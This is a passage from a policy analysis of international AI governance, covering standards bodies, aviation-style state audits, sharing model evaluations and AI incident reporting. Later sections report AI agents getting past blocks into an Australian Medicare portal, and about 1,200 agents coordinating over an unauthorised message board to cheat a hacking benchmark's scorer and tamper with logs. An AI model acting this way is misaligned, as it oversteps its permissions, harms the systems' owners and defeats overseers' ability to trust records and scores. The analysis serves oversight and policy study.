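Writing a standard requires no inspectors, because anyone can read the published text and try it out. But developers benefit from weak standards, and most of the people who could write good ones work for developers, as Trager et al. acknowledge. International bodies have addressed this conflict of interest through their membership rules. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsibly sourced timber, gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. A standards body for AI could divide votes in a similar way while taking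 advice from company engineers.

Writing standards also carries a risk of leaks. Trager et al. think a body would write standards most effectively if it knew the leading training methods, but it might then help those methods spread. Tests for dangerous capabilities may raise the same problem, though tests for bias probably do not. The national institutes that already run dangerous-capability tests are a safer place to agree on the sensitive details.

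Thresholds are more political. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define the class of models their rules cover. Fifteen of those rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. In 2023, Trager and his co-authors suggested, as an example, licensing models above 10^24 operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25 and California's is 10^26. A data centre that needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations can perform 10^24 in about seven hours, so the choice of threshold determines whether a rule covers a few projects or many.

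Experts can advise on where to set the compute threshold, but they cannot say how much burden a country should accept for a given amount of safety. A government whose main developer is just below the threshold also has a reason to leave it unchanged. Governments therefore have to negotiate the threshold, and because the result is public, no inspector needs to verify it. They do need a way to change it without a new treaty, since better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less compute. Determining whether a particular model has crossed the threshold requires compute accounting.

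Checking that states apply the rules fails both main tests, because a state may go easy on its companies to give them an advantage, and outsiders who read its laws still cannot see how its officials apply them. Aviation has the most developed solution to this problem.

### How aviation does it

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that almost every country belongs to. ICAO's standards fill 19 annexes to the convention, and the system works in five steps.

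1. Panels of government and industry experts draft a standard, and ICAO consults the member states. Its Council, which those states elect, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect about three months later unless a majority of the member states register disapproval. The whole process usually takes about two years.
2. A state that cannot or will not comply must file a difference, a notice explaining how its own rules depart from the standard. For an amendment it has 60 days from adoption. ICAO passes the notice on to the other states, so opting out is legal but public.
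3. National regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, put the standard into domestic rules. They license the pilots and airlines and inspect them. ICAO issues no licences.
4. ICAO audits the regulators. Its auditors ask whether the state has the laws, the staff and the procedures to supervise its own aviation industry.
5. Other states decide what to do about a bad result. The FAA makes its own assessment of foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum.

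National agencies carry out the third step, and the fourth is an audit of states. ICAO has no enforcement power of its own, so penalties come from countries that control a market others want to enter. The first step's rule that silence counts as consent would suit an AI threshold, because a few reluctant governments could not delay a revision by doing nothing. However, two years would be too long to wait for a revised AI threshold.

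Audits cover eight areas, from legislation and licensing to accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it has satisfactory arrangements, according to the South African law firm Deneys. ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* records almost 100 audit activities over those three years and an average score of 68.67%. Accident investigation averaged much lower, at 56.05%. The worldwide average for 2025 was 69%, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*.

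An ICAO audit score measures a state's aviation oversight system and is little direct guide to how safely its airlines fly. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported a score of 70.05% for its 2025 audit, down from the previous one, and no significant safety issues. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*, and South Africa received a preliminary 95.12% the same month. The Nigerian and South African scores come from validation missions, in which ICAO checks whether a state has fixed earlier failings, while New Zealand's comes from a new audit, so the gap does not show that New Zealand's airlines are the most dangerous of the three. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* notes that even a "significant safety concern" need not mean that anything is wrong with an airline or an aircraft.

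The audits seem to work reasonably well as a way of improving weak regulators. Nigeria's rise followed a formal plan to correct the problems the auditors had found. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. A small staff can run such a programme. ICAO (2025) lists between 14 and 29 auditors in each of six technical areas. The total is at most 123, and probably lower because one person can be counted in several areas.

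### An "ICAO for AI"

Some people would like to copy the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) more or less whole for AI. They are encouraged by the 1944 negotiations in Chicago, where delegates agreed on common rules for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences even though they disagreed about commercial rights. The Americans wanted open competition in the air, and the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. Neither side won, and countries have mostly traded landing rights in bilateral deals ever since. An "ICAO for AI" would likewise set safety standards for everybody and leave export controls and access to chips to bilateral deals or smaller groups.

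This approach is attractive because governments could begin without settling their rivalry. But keeping safety standards separate from commercial disputes would be harder than in aviation, where a rule about reporting the weather does not affect who gets the route from London to New York. A rule that imposes duties above a certain amount of training compute is a safety measure, but it also burdens whoever is trying to catch up, so negotiating the threshold would reopen the commercial dispute.

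Aviation standards also rest on tests that engineers broadly accept and on decades of accident investigations. AI has fewer accepted tests and fewer investigations to draw on, and the UN panel calls AI evaluation methods underdeveloped. An AI body could copy ICAO's procedure immediately, but for some years it would have fewer standards to put in its annexes.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

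Trager and his co-authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, developed a detailed proposal based on the aviation model. An International AI Organization would develop minimum standards with national regulators and then certify countries. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. A developer would deal with its own regulator and would meet international officials only if its government asked for them.

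The standards could require each country to issue separate licences for developing and releasing models above a compute threshold, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The companies would have to show that their systems were secure. Data centre operators would have to account for the chips they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

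Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Participating states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. In a stronger version, a country must pass these bans into law before it can be certified. Normally, governments are reluctant to punish one another, and each hopes that another will go first. With the bans already in law, governments would have to act to avoid punishing. The proposal therefore fixes the loss L in the deterrence formula in advance.

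The evidence cited for this is a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with trade or finance provisions are the most likely to achieve their aims. The finding is encouraging but may partly reflect selection, because governments probably write trade penalties into the treaties they already mean to enforce.

An import ban is harder to enforce on AI than on aircraft, because a customs officer can see which country an aircraft comes from but not which model helped to design a pump. Trager and his co-authors accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the legal tools would have to develop. The penalty would also be weakest where it mattered most, because a ban on American AI would hurt the hospitals and banks that use it, making the threat difficult to believe. Trager and his co-authors also recognise that if a few key markets left, others could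 follow until the stronger version collapsed.

The proposal is better at protecting secrets and at dealing with poor countries. Domestic regulators handle the companies, so no foreign inspector learns a leading developer's methods. The authors think foreign inspectors would probably learn them if an international body examined the most advanced firms itself. A country without the engineers for its own agency could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to fine them.

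### What a state audit would miss

An audit team visiting a national AI agency could ask whether developers must declare large training runs in advance, how many of the agency's engineers can check such declarations, and whether the agency has ever refused a licence. It could also pick ten files and trace how the agency handled each one. These checks would soon expose an agency that approved whatever companies sent it, and that alone would give other governments much information they now lack.

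An audit of a regulator's files would not reveal a hidden training run, because the run has no file. If a company is hiding the run from a competent regulator, the audit helps a little by keeping the regulator competent. If the government is hiding or conducting the run, the regulator may not know about it or may have orders to keep quiet. The auditors would then give the agency the good mark it deserved without learning about the run.

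More frequent audits would not change this much. ICAO's rate of about 100 activities in three years, spread over 193 states, is about one per state every six years. At that rate, the chance that a 29-day training run would be under way on the day the auditors arrived is little more than 1%. Few countries have frontier developers, so AI auditors could visit those countries every year, which would raise the chance to about 8%, but they would still be in the regulator's office and not in the data centre.

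Aviation has not needed anything stronger because aircraft have to go abroad to be useful. When an airline flies to Frankfurt, German officials can inspect the plane. By contrast, a state can train a model in secret and use it at home for years. The exemptions are similar. The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft, and Trager and his co-authors exclude AI that a state builds under its own authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. They expected arms control to take longer and did not want civilian rules to wait for it. That was sensible, but a certificate would therefore provide no evidence about a rival's military projects.

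### Where each task should go

| Task | Placement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing published evidence | Independent scientists with a small permanent office | Governments insist on approving the text; a separate, faster report would then be necessary |
| Checking a company's unpublished results | The national agency where the company is based, with unconfirmed claims marked as such | Other governments distrust that agency and mean to act on the result |
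| Writing technical standards | A network body of agencies and engineers, with balanced voting | Drafting requires secret methods; only agencies that already have access should then take part |
| Setting a threshold | Governments together, on expert advice, with silence counting as consent | Reliable capability tests make compute a poor trigger |
| Applying the rules to companies | National agencies | A state lacks the staff and asks for international monitoring |
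| Checking that states apply the rules | A small international team carrying out state audits | States with frontier developers refuse to take part |
| Finding a hidden training run | Neither assessors nor state auditors; this falls to compute accounting and on-site verification | Developers can no longer train a frontier model without outsiders noticing |

The placement of state audits is the least secure of these. It depends on the United States and China, or at least one of them, letting foreigners examine a regulator's files. That is less intrusive than inspecting a data centre, and both countries already accept such audits in aviation. If both refused, the remaining states could still audit one another, but the auditors would spend much of their time with agencies that had no frontier developer to regulate.

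## Sharing evaluations of AI models

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might ask a model 200 graduate-level chemistry questions and count the right answers, or put it in a simulated company network and see whether it can steal a password. A regulator's files on a frontier developer would contain many such results, and anyone abroad who reads them needs to know how far to trust them.

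Sharing evaluations involves four tasks: getting agencies to agree on methods, running the tests, sending the results to agencies elsewhere, and confirming that the model tested is the one in use. Governments have made the most progress on methods, through a network of national institutes.

### The international network

The network resulted from a declaration that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the declaration but are not individual members.

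The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In San Diego in December 2025, its members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and a narrower focus on the science of testing. Britain became coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Because the coordinator is also a member, the body is close to a pure network.

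Dropping the word "safety" from the network's name probably made it easier for the American government to stay. The U.S. member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

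The members have also tested models together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 that measured the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. Anyone can download that model, so the institutes needed no special access. Later rounds covered safeguards in ten languages and then AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The institutes learned at least as much about their own methods as about the models. Small differences in set-up could change a result, and people had to check the scores from automatic graders.

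### What the members agree on

The principles from San Diego appeared in February 2026 in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight areas of agreement. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and report how uncertain the result is. They should also check transcripts for faults and consider other languages and cultures, because a safeguard may not work equally well in all of them.

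Agencies that ignore these principles can honestly report very different results for the same model. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of ten. An agency that allows a single attempt will probably record a failure. An agency that allows 20 attempts and counts any success has an 88% chance of recording a success (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). The right number of attempts depends on whether the agency wants to know how the model usually performs or what a persistent attacker could get it to do.

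Chance can also produce differences. Suppose two agencies each ask a model 100 different questions of the same difficulty, and it scores 60% in one country and 68% in the other. The standard error of the gap is about seven points, so the eight-point gap could easily be luck. With 2,000 questions each, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and the same gap would need another explanation, such as the wording of the prompts.

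In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*, for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer. They advise evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but to adapt the prompts when testing the most a model can do. Evaluators who adjust the prompts during testing should record each change and its effect. Software often does the grading, so evaluators should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements. They should also watch for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training and scores too well. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but makes the test harder for others to repeat.

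The guidance is sensible but covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, that somebody else has already designed. It leaves out:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't

It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two agencies could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

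The guidance does not yet cover tests of agents, which were involved in the containment failures of summer 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members intend to work on agents next. Singapore's institute has already published advice on testing whole systems, including the software around the model. France's institute has suggested how to set priorities when money and access are short. It recommends first asking what decision the results could change, and starting with light tests.

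### What the network cannot do

The network has no power over companies, so it cannot require them to hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. Some of its members have little power at home either. When France set up its institute, INESIA, in early 2025, LeMagIT described it as a federation of four existing bodies with no legal status and a mainly advisory role. By contrast, the EU's representative in the network, the AI Office, also enforces the AI Act.

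China is not a member of the network and seems unlikely to join while the American member talks of countering authoritarian influence. Members can test Chinese models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, but they need a Chinese company's agreement to test a model it keeps private. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing may help with incidents, but it does not give either country's evaluators access to the other's models.

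The network can still help its members test better, and a company may be more willing to give access to a competent agency. But outsiders generally have to rely on developers' own views of the most serious risks, such as offensive hacking and biological weapons, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026). INESIA plans to build a counterweight to the companies' analyses in 2026 and 2027.

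### What access adds

Anyone with an account can test the version of a model that a company sells. A cooperative developer can give an agency the model before release, a version without the filters that block dangerous requests, and records of how the model reasoned.

The unfiltered version is especially informative. Suppose a model completes 60 out of 100 harmful tasks without its filters and three with them. From both results, the agency knows that the public product is fairly well protected, and that almost all that protection would disappear if someone stole the weights. An outsider who could test only the public product would see three successes and might conclude that the model was incapable of most of the tasks.

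Even with full access, a good result does not prove that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet serve as certification. It also reports an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model failing a test for a dangerous capability is better evidence than a model passing one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help a novice build a weapon, but one that answers them well may not be able to help either. Righetti suggests starting with a result that would persuade policymakers, such as one from a randomised trial with non-experts, and working backwards to design the test.

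A foreign agency's access also depends on the developer's government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). A foreign agency in the middle of a test could have lost its access that day, and the same could happen under any plan in which each country tests American models itself.

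### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside "embedded evaluators" work inside their laboratories, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that an evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model was in development. Checkpoints would apply when the model showed specified dangerous capabilities, and the evaluator could test whether it had crossed the agreed thresholds.

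Having an evaluator present during training could be a real improvement on testing a finished model shortly before release. The evaluator can see models that the company never sells, and can ask why a test changed or why a result is missing. Zhao contrasts this with China, where regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role in the laboratory. Official Chinese guidance does warn that models may deceive evaluators, and calls for developers to validate safety during training.

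Despite their access, the evaluators would be independent of the company. They could work for a private testing organisation, a national agency or, in principle, an international body. A private organisation could start soonest, but if the company chose and paid it, it would have an incentive to stay on good terms with the company. A national agency has its own budget and may have legal powers to fall back on. International staff would have the most credibility abroad, but a security service would find them the hardest to accept.

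The best employer for evaluators at present is probably the national agency of the country where the laboratory is, which could hire specialists from private organisations. Whoever employs them, a company that gives access under a voluntary pledge can withdraw it, so the evaluators would do some of an inspector's work without an inspector's rights. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the further problem of making the results useful. Evaluators who may not publish anything are of little use to another government, however much they are allowed to see. The terms of access should therefore set in advance which findings evaluators can pass on, and the company should not be able to veto their release.

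### The Paris commitments and a public directory

French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online on 9 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The French presidency published the resulting text that day under the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text appears in Canada as a "joint declaration" and on the Dutch government's side as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

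Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) summarises their three commitments: to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to hold everyone in the industry to principles of responsibility, and to improve information sharing and early warnings. The ten companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Four civil society organisations also signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and supported closer exchanges on risk assessment, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Some press reports count Japan as an endorser, but it is not among the six governments on the official Canadian list.

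Libnanews (2026) reports that the evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results will go into a public directory. A standard format would let readers compare models from different companies, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

The French presidency set no timetable and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that such promises have failed before when no regulators followed them up. They are right about enforcement, but a directory could still be useful. A company that has promised to publish in a standard format will find it harder to leave out an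 awkward test, at least if its competitors include theirs.

Some results need protection. Canada's institute, in its contribution to the network's work, argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold hazardous test questions and details of how evaluators got past a model's safeguards. However, tests of the most dangerous capabilities also produce the most sensitive results, and a company has a reason to call a bad result sensitive. The national agency should therefore decide which results are sensitive. The directory could then list every test, including those with withheld results, and name the agency that withheld them. Other agencies could request the details through a closed channel.

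The American government has been less open about its own methods. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government uses a secret framework to decide which frontier models companies may release. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the framework and sued for it, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus says these reveal it only "very partly". If foreign agencies cannot read the rules behind the American tests, they will learn little from knowing that a model passed.

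### Is the tested model the one in use?

If an agency tests a model in March and the company releases it in May, the company may have trained it further, changed its filters or connected it to new tools in between. These changes are usually innocent, but they mean the test result no longer applies to the released product.

Agencies can check whether a model's weights have changed since a test by using a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different code. The agency records the code at the time of the test, and someone with access to the company's servers later calculates it again. If the codes match, the weights are the same. The hash doesn't cover the filters or tools around the model, so the agency has to record those separately. It also can't prove that the company is running that file rather than another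 one.

Outsiders can check remotely whether a public product uses the model that was tested. They could ask the tested model a fixed set of questions, keep the answers secret and repeat the questions after release. If a substitute model answered 5% of such questions differently, 60 questions would reveal the substitution about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). This assumes that the original model always gives the same answer. Many products vary their answers at random, and outsiders would then need more questions and a statistical comparison.

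When a company uses a model only internally, someone inside the company has to confirm which version is running. An embedded evaluator could do this routinely. If another government suspects that the home agency is helping the company hide a substituted version, only an outsider with a right of entry could find out whether that is true.

### A treaty with the power to pause

Scholefield and her co-authors propose giving the institutes far more authority. Under their treaty, developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the company's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because large projects may continue as long as they satisfy the auditors.

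The proposal builds on existing institutes, which partly answers Komaitis's objection that experts are scarce. It also calls for examining security and governance alongside the model, which makes sense because test results are hard to interpret.

The earlier treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A data centre that needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations could perform 10^21 in 25 seconds. A threshold at the low end would therefore require the institutes to oversee a huge number of ordinary projects, leaving their experts little time for the dangerous ones.

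Deciding what to do after an inconclusive test is harder, and many tests will be inconclusive while the methods are immature. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with the campaigners Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". An inconclusive test would let a project continue if the network had to prove danger, but would stop it if the company had to prove safety. The treaty's negotiators would probably argue more about who has the burden of proof than about any test.

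They would also have to decide how the institutes vote. If a pause needs unanimity, the developer's government can veto it. If a majority is enough, the United States would have to let foreign institutes stop an American company's project, which the current administration clearly would not accept. The existing network can agree on testing methods because nobody loses much by adopting them. Members would have more to lose if the network could pause projects, so governments would soon send diplomats as well as engineers to its meetings.

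### Should governments accept each other's results?

Under mutual recognition, an agency accepts a competent foreign agency's test results instead of repeating the test. If ten members each tested the same 12 new models a year, they would carry out 120 evaluations, but with full recognition they would need only 12. Members could use their scarce experts for new problems, and companies would not have to answer the same questions ten times. A country with few specialists would also receive results it could not produce itself.

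Recognition also protects secrets, because an unreleased model or a set of dangerous questions could leak from any agency that receives it. If each of ten agencies independently had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%.

Similarly, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have since 1981 accepted each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and standards of good practice. But a government that doubts the results can buy the same chemical and repeat the test, which it cannot do with an unreleased AI model.

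The main objection is that a state may evaluate its own national champion too leniently. Canada, for example, has a conflict of interest. Its institute belongs to the network that sets testing practice, and according to Global News, its government announced a 1.6 billion dollar investment in Cohere in the weeks before the Paris meeting. The investment isn't evidence that the institute would shade a result, but a competitor's government could reasonably wonder whether it would. The bank regulators in Verdier's study became more lenient towards their own firms after agreeing on a common standard.

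France and Germany agreed in Bonn in July 2026 to strengthen cooperation between their evaluation bodies. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that the two governments want a European capacity to test models before they leave the job to private laboratories or foreign authorities. This is still mostly an ambition, because their declaration specifies neither projects nor funding.

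The risk of favouritism justifies repeating some tests, but not all of them. Suppose the home agency runs 20 tests and softens four of the results. A foreign agency that repeats five tests, chosen at random, has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the four. The repeated test must also be precise enough to reveal the difference. The home agency would not know in advance which tests would be repeated, so softening any result would be risky. The foreign agency must choose from a list of tests agreed beforehand, because otherwise the home agency could leave out the ones it expected to go badly.

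For public models, agencies can accept each other's evaluations and repeat a random sample of them. This should work well, and they could begin now. To repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model, a partner agency needs consent from both the company and its home government, and would probably have to work on the company's premises under managed access. If either refuses, other agencies should treat the result as unconfirmed. Repeat testing, like a state audit, would not reveal a model that the state itself was hiding.

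| Task | Placement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on methods | The existing network of national institutes | The methods reveal how to cause harm; only agencies that can keep them secure should then take part |
| Running the tests | The national agency where the developer is based, with evaluators inside the company and a foreign agency repeating a random sample | The developer or its government refuses the foreign agency, and other states intend to act on the result; international staff may then be necessary |
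| Exchanging results | A public directory, with a closed channel between agencies for sensitive details and a small secretariat to run both | Companies, not agencies, decide what to withhold |
| Confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Any competent outsider for public models; the home agency for internal ones | A treaty limits internal models and rivals doubt the home agency; inspectors with a right of entry should then check |

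## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

An incident report describes what a model has already done, unlike an evaluation, which tries to predict what it might do. Handling an incident involves five tasks: detecting it, notifying the people affected, classifying it by type and severity, sharing the lessons with others who run similar systems, and investigating why it happened. Each task can fail separately. For example, a company might notice a breach within minutes but tell nobody for a month, or a victim might be warned promptly but never learn the cause.

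### The Medicare breach, day by day

In June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent research public spending on medicine as an internal test. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way past the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following weeks from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

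The agent got in early on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach counting from the Australian date, they emailed Services Australia, which administers Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

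| Stage | Days | Contact point in a network | Legal duty to report | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | 54 | No saving | No saving, unless the law also requires monitoring | A find only by luck, among billions of runs |
| Discovery to email | 29 | Little saving, since OpenAI already had an address | Most of the delay | Some saving, if permanently on site and free to tell the victim |
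| Email to prime minister's office | 9 | Most of the delay | Some saving, if the law names the recipient | No saving |

Detection took longest, and Australia's own systems never noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The most promising remedy so far is automated monitoring. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. A law could require such monitoring, and an inspector or an embedded evaluator could check that it was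 switched on.

A legal duty to report would have helped most with the next 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A three-day deadline would have shortened it by 26 days. Senior contacts were no substitute for a legal duty. Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, when the security team had known of the breach for about three weeks.

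But a reporting deadline that starts at discovery rewards companies for not looking for incidents. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for past incidents, and by October it had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. A rival that searched less would have had fewer reports to file. The duty to report should therefore come with a duty to monitor, and probably some leniency for companies that come forward. Australia seems to be moving this way. Its plans offer some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though the length of the reporting period is still unclear.

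The last nine days were the easiest to avoid, because a contact point with staff on duty at night would have read the email at once and known whom to call. The contact point should receive warnings directly from foreign companies. If OpenAI had to go through an American agency first, the warning could wait in another inbox, and another government could hold it back. The company can send its home agency a copy.

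Australia doesn't have a reporting duty yet. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but these only ask officials to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI let in three outside researchers. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked on the company's premises for a total of six days. They published it on 26 August, 44 days after the incident ended.

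About 1,200 agents working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, each in its own closed test environment, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the exercises, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, including by tampering with logs. Hugging Face could see from its own servers that somebody had broken in, but to find out why, it would have needed the agents' messages and reasoning, which only OpenAI held.

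OpenAI also set the terms. It could redact the report, and it defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, although Wijk and colleagues also looked at dates back to 26 June. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is worth something because they staked their reputations on it, but readers can't check it. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets after a plane crash.

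METR itself has asked for independent investigators to go further and establish whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. An inquiry of the narrower kind has been completed in six days.

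Even so, other governments learned more from these three visitors than from Australia's official review. The Australian government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Services Australia helped carry out the review despite having a conflict of interest, since the agent had entered its portal and its staff had missed the email.

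### Three older arrangements

Computer security, nuclear power and aviation each have an international system for incidents.

| | FIRST, the forum of computer incident response teams | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | Aviation accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A team that finds an attack or a flaw, to other teams that may need to know | The state where the accident happened, to states at risk and to the IAEA | The state where the aircraft crashed, to the states that registered, operated, designed and built it |
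| What obliges them | Nothing in the network itself; national law or a contract may | A treaty duty to notify "forthwith" | The Chicago Convention and its Annex 13 |
| Who investigates | Each team, for its own organisation or country | The state itself; IAEA experts come by invitation | An investigation authority of the state where it crashed, with representatives of the other states taking part |

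The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) would be the quickest model to copy for AI incidents. Its hundreds of members include companies, universities and governments, and existing members vouch for new ones. Members mark each message with a traffic-light code that ranges from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). They also maintain a system that scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

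There is no widely accepted scale for rating the severity of AI incidents. *Government of Australia*, a page in the public AI Incident Database, lists a Medicare breach alongside a consultancy report with apparently invented citations. Both belong in a database, but only the breach would justify urgently alerting an official in another country.

Politics has limited trust between the members of FIRST. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Warnings between the suspended members and the rest might have been especially useful at those times.

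The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months of the disaster, governments wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It obliges a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send significant radiation across a border, but it does not give anyone the right to inspect the site. Governments keep contact points for these reports.

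The gap became obvious in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected harmless levels of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its plant there was responsible, and no state had sent a notification. Neighbouring countries still knew that something had happened, because radioactive material drifts across borders and instruments can detect it. An agent in Australia's portal would have left no comparable trace to alert the country.

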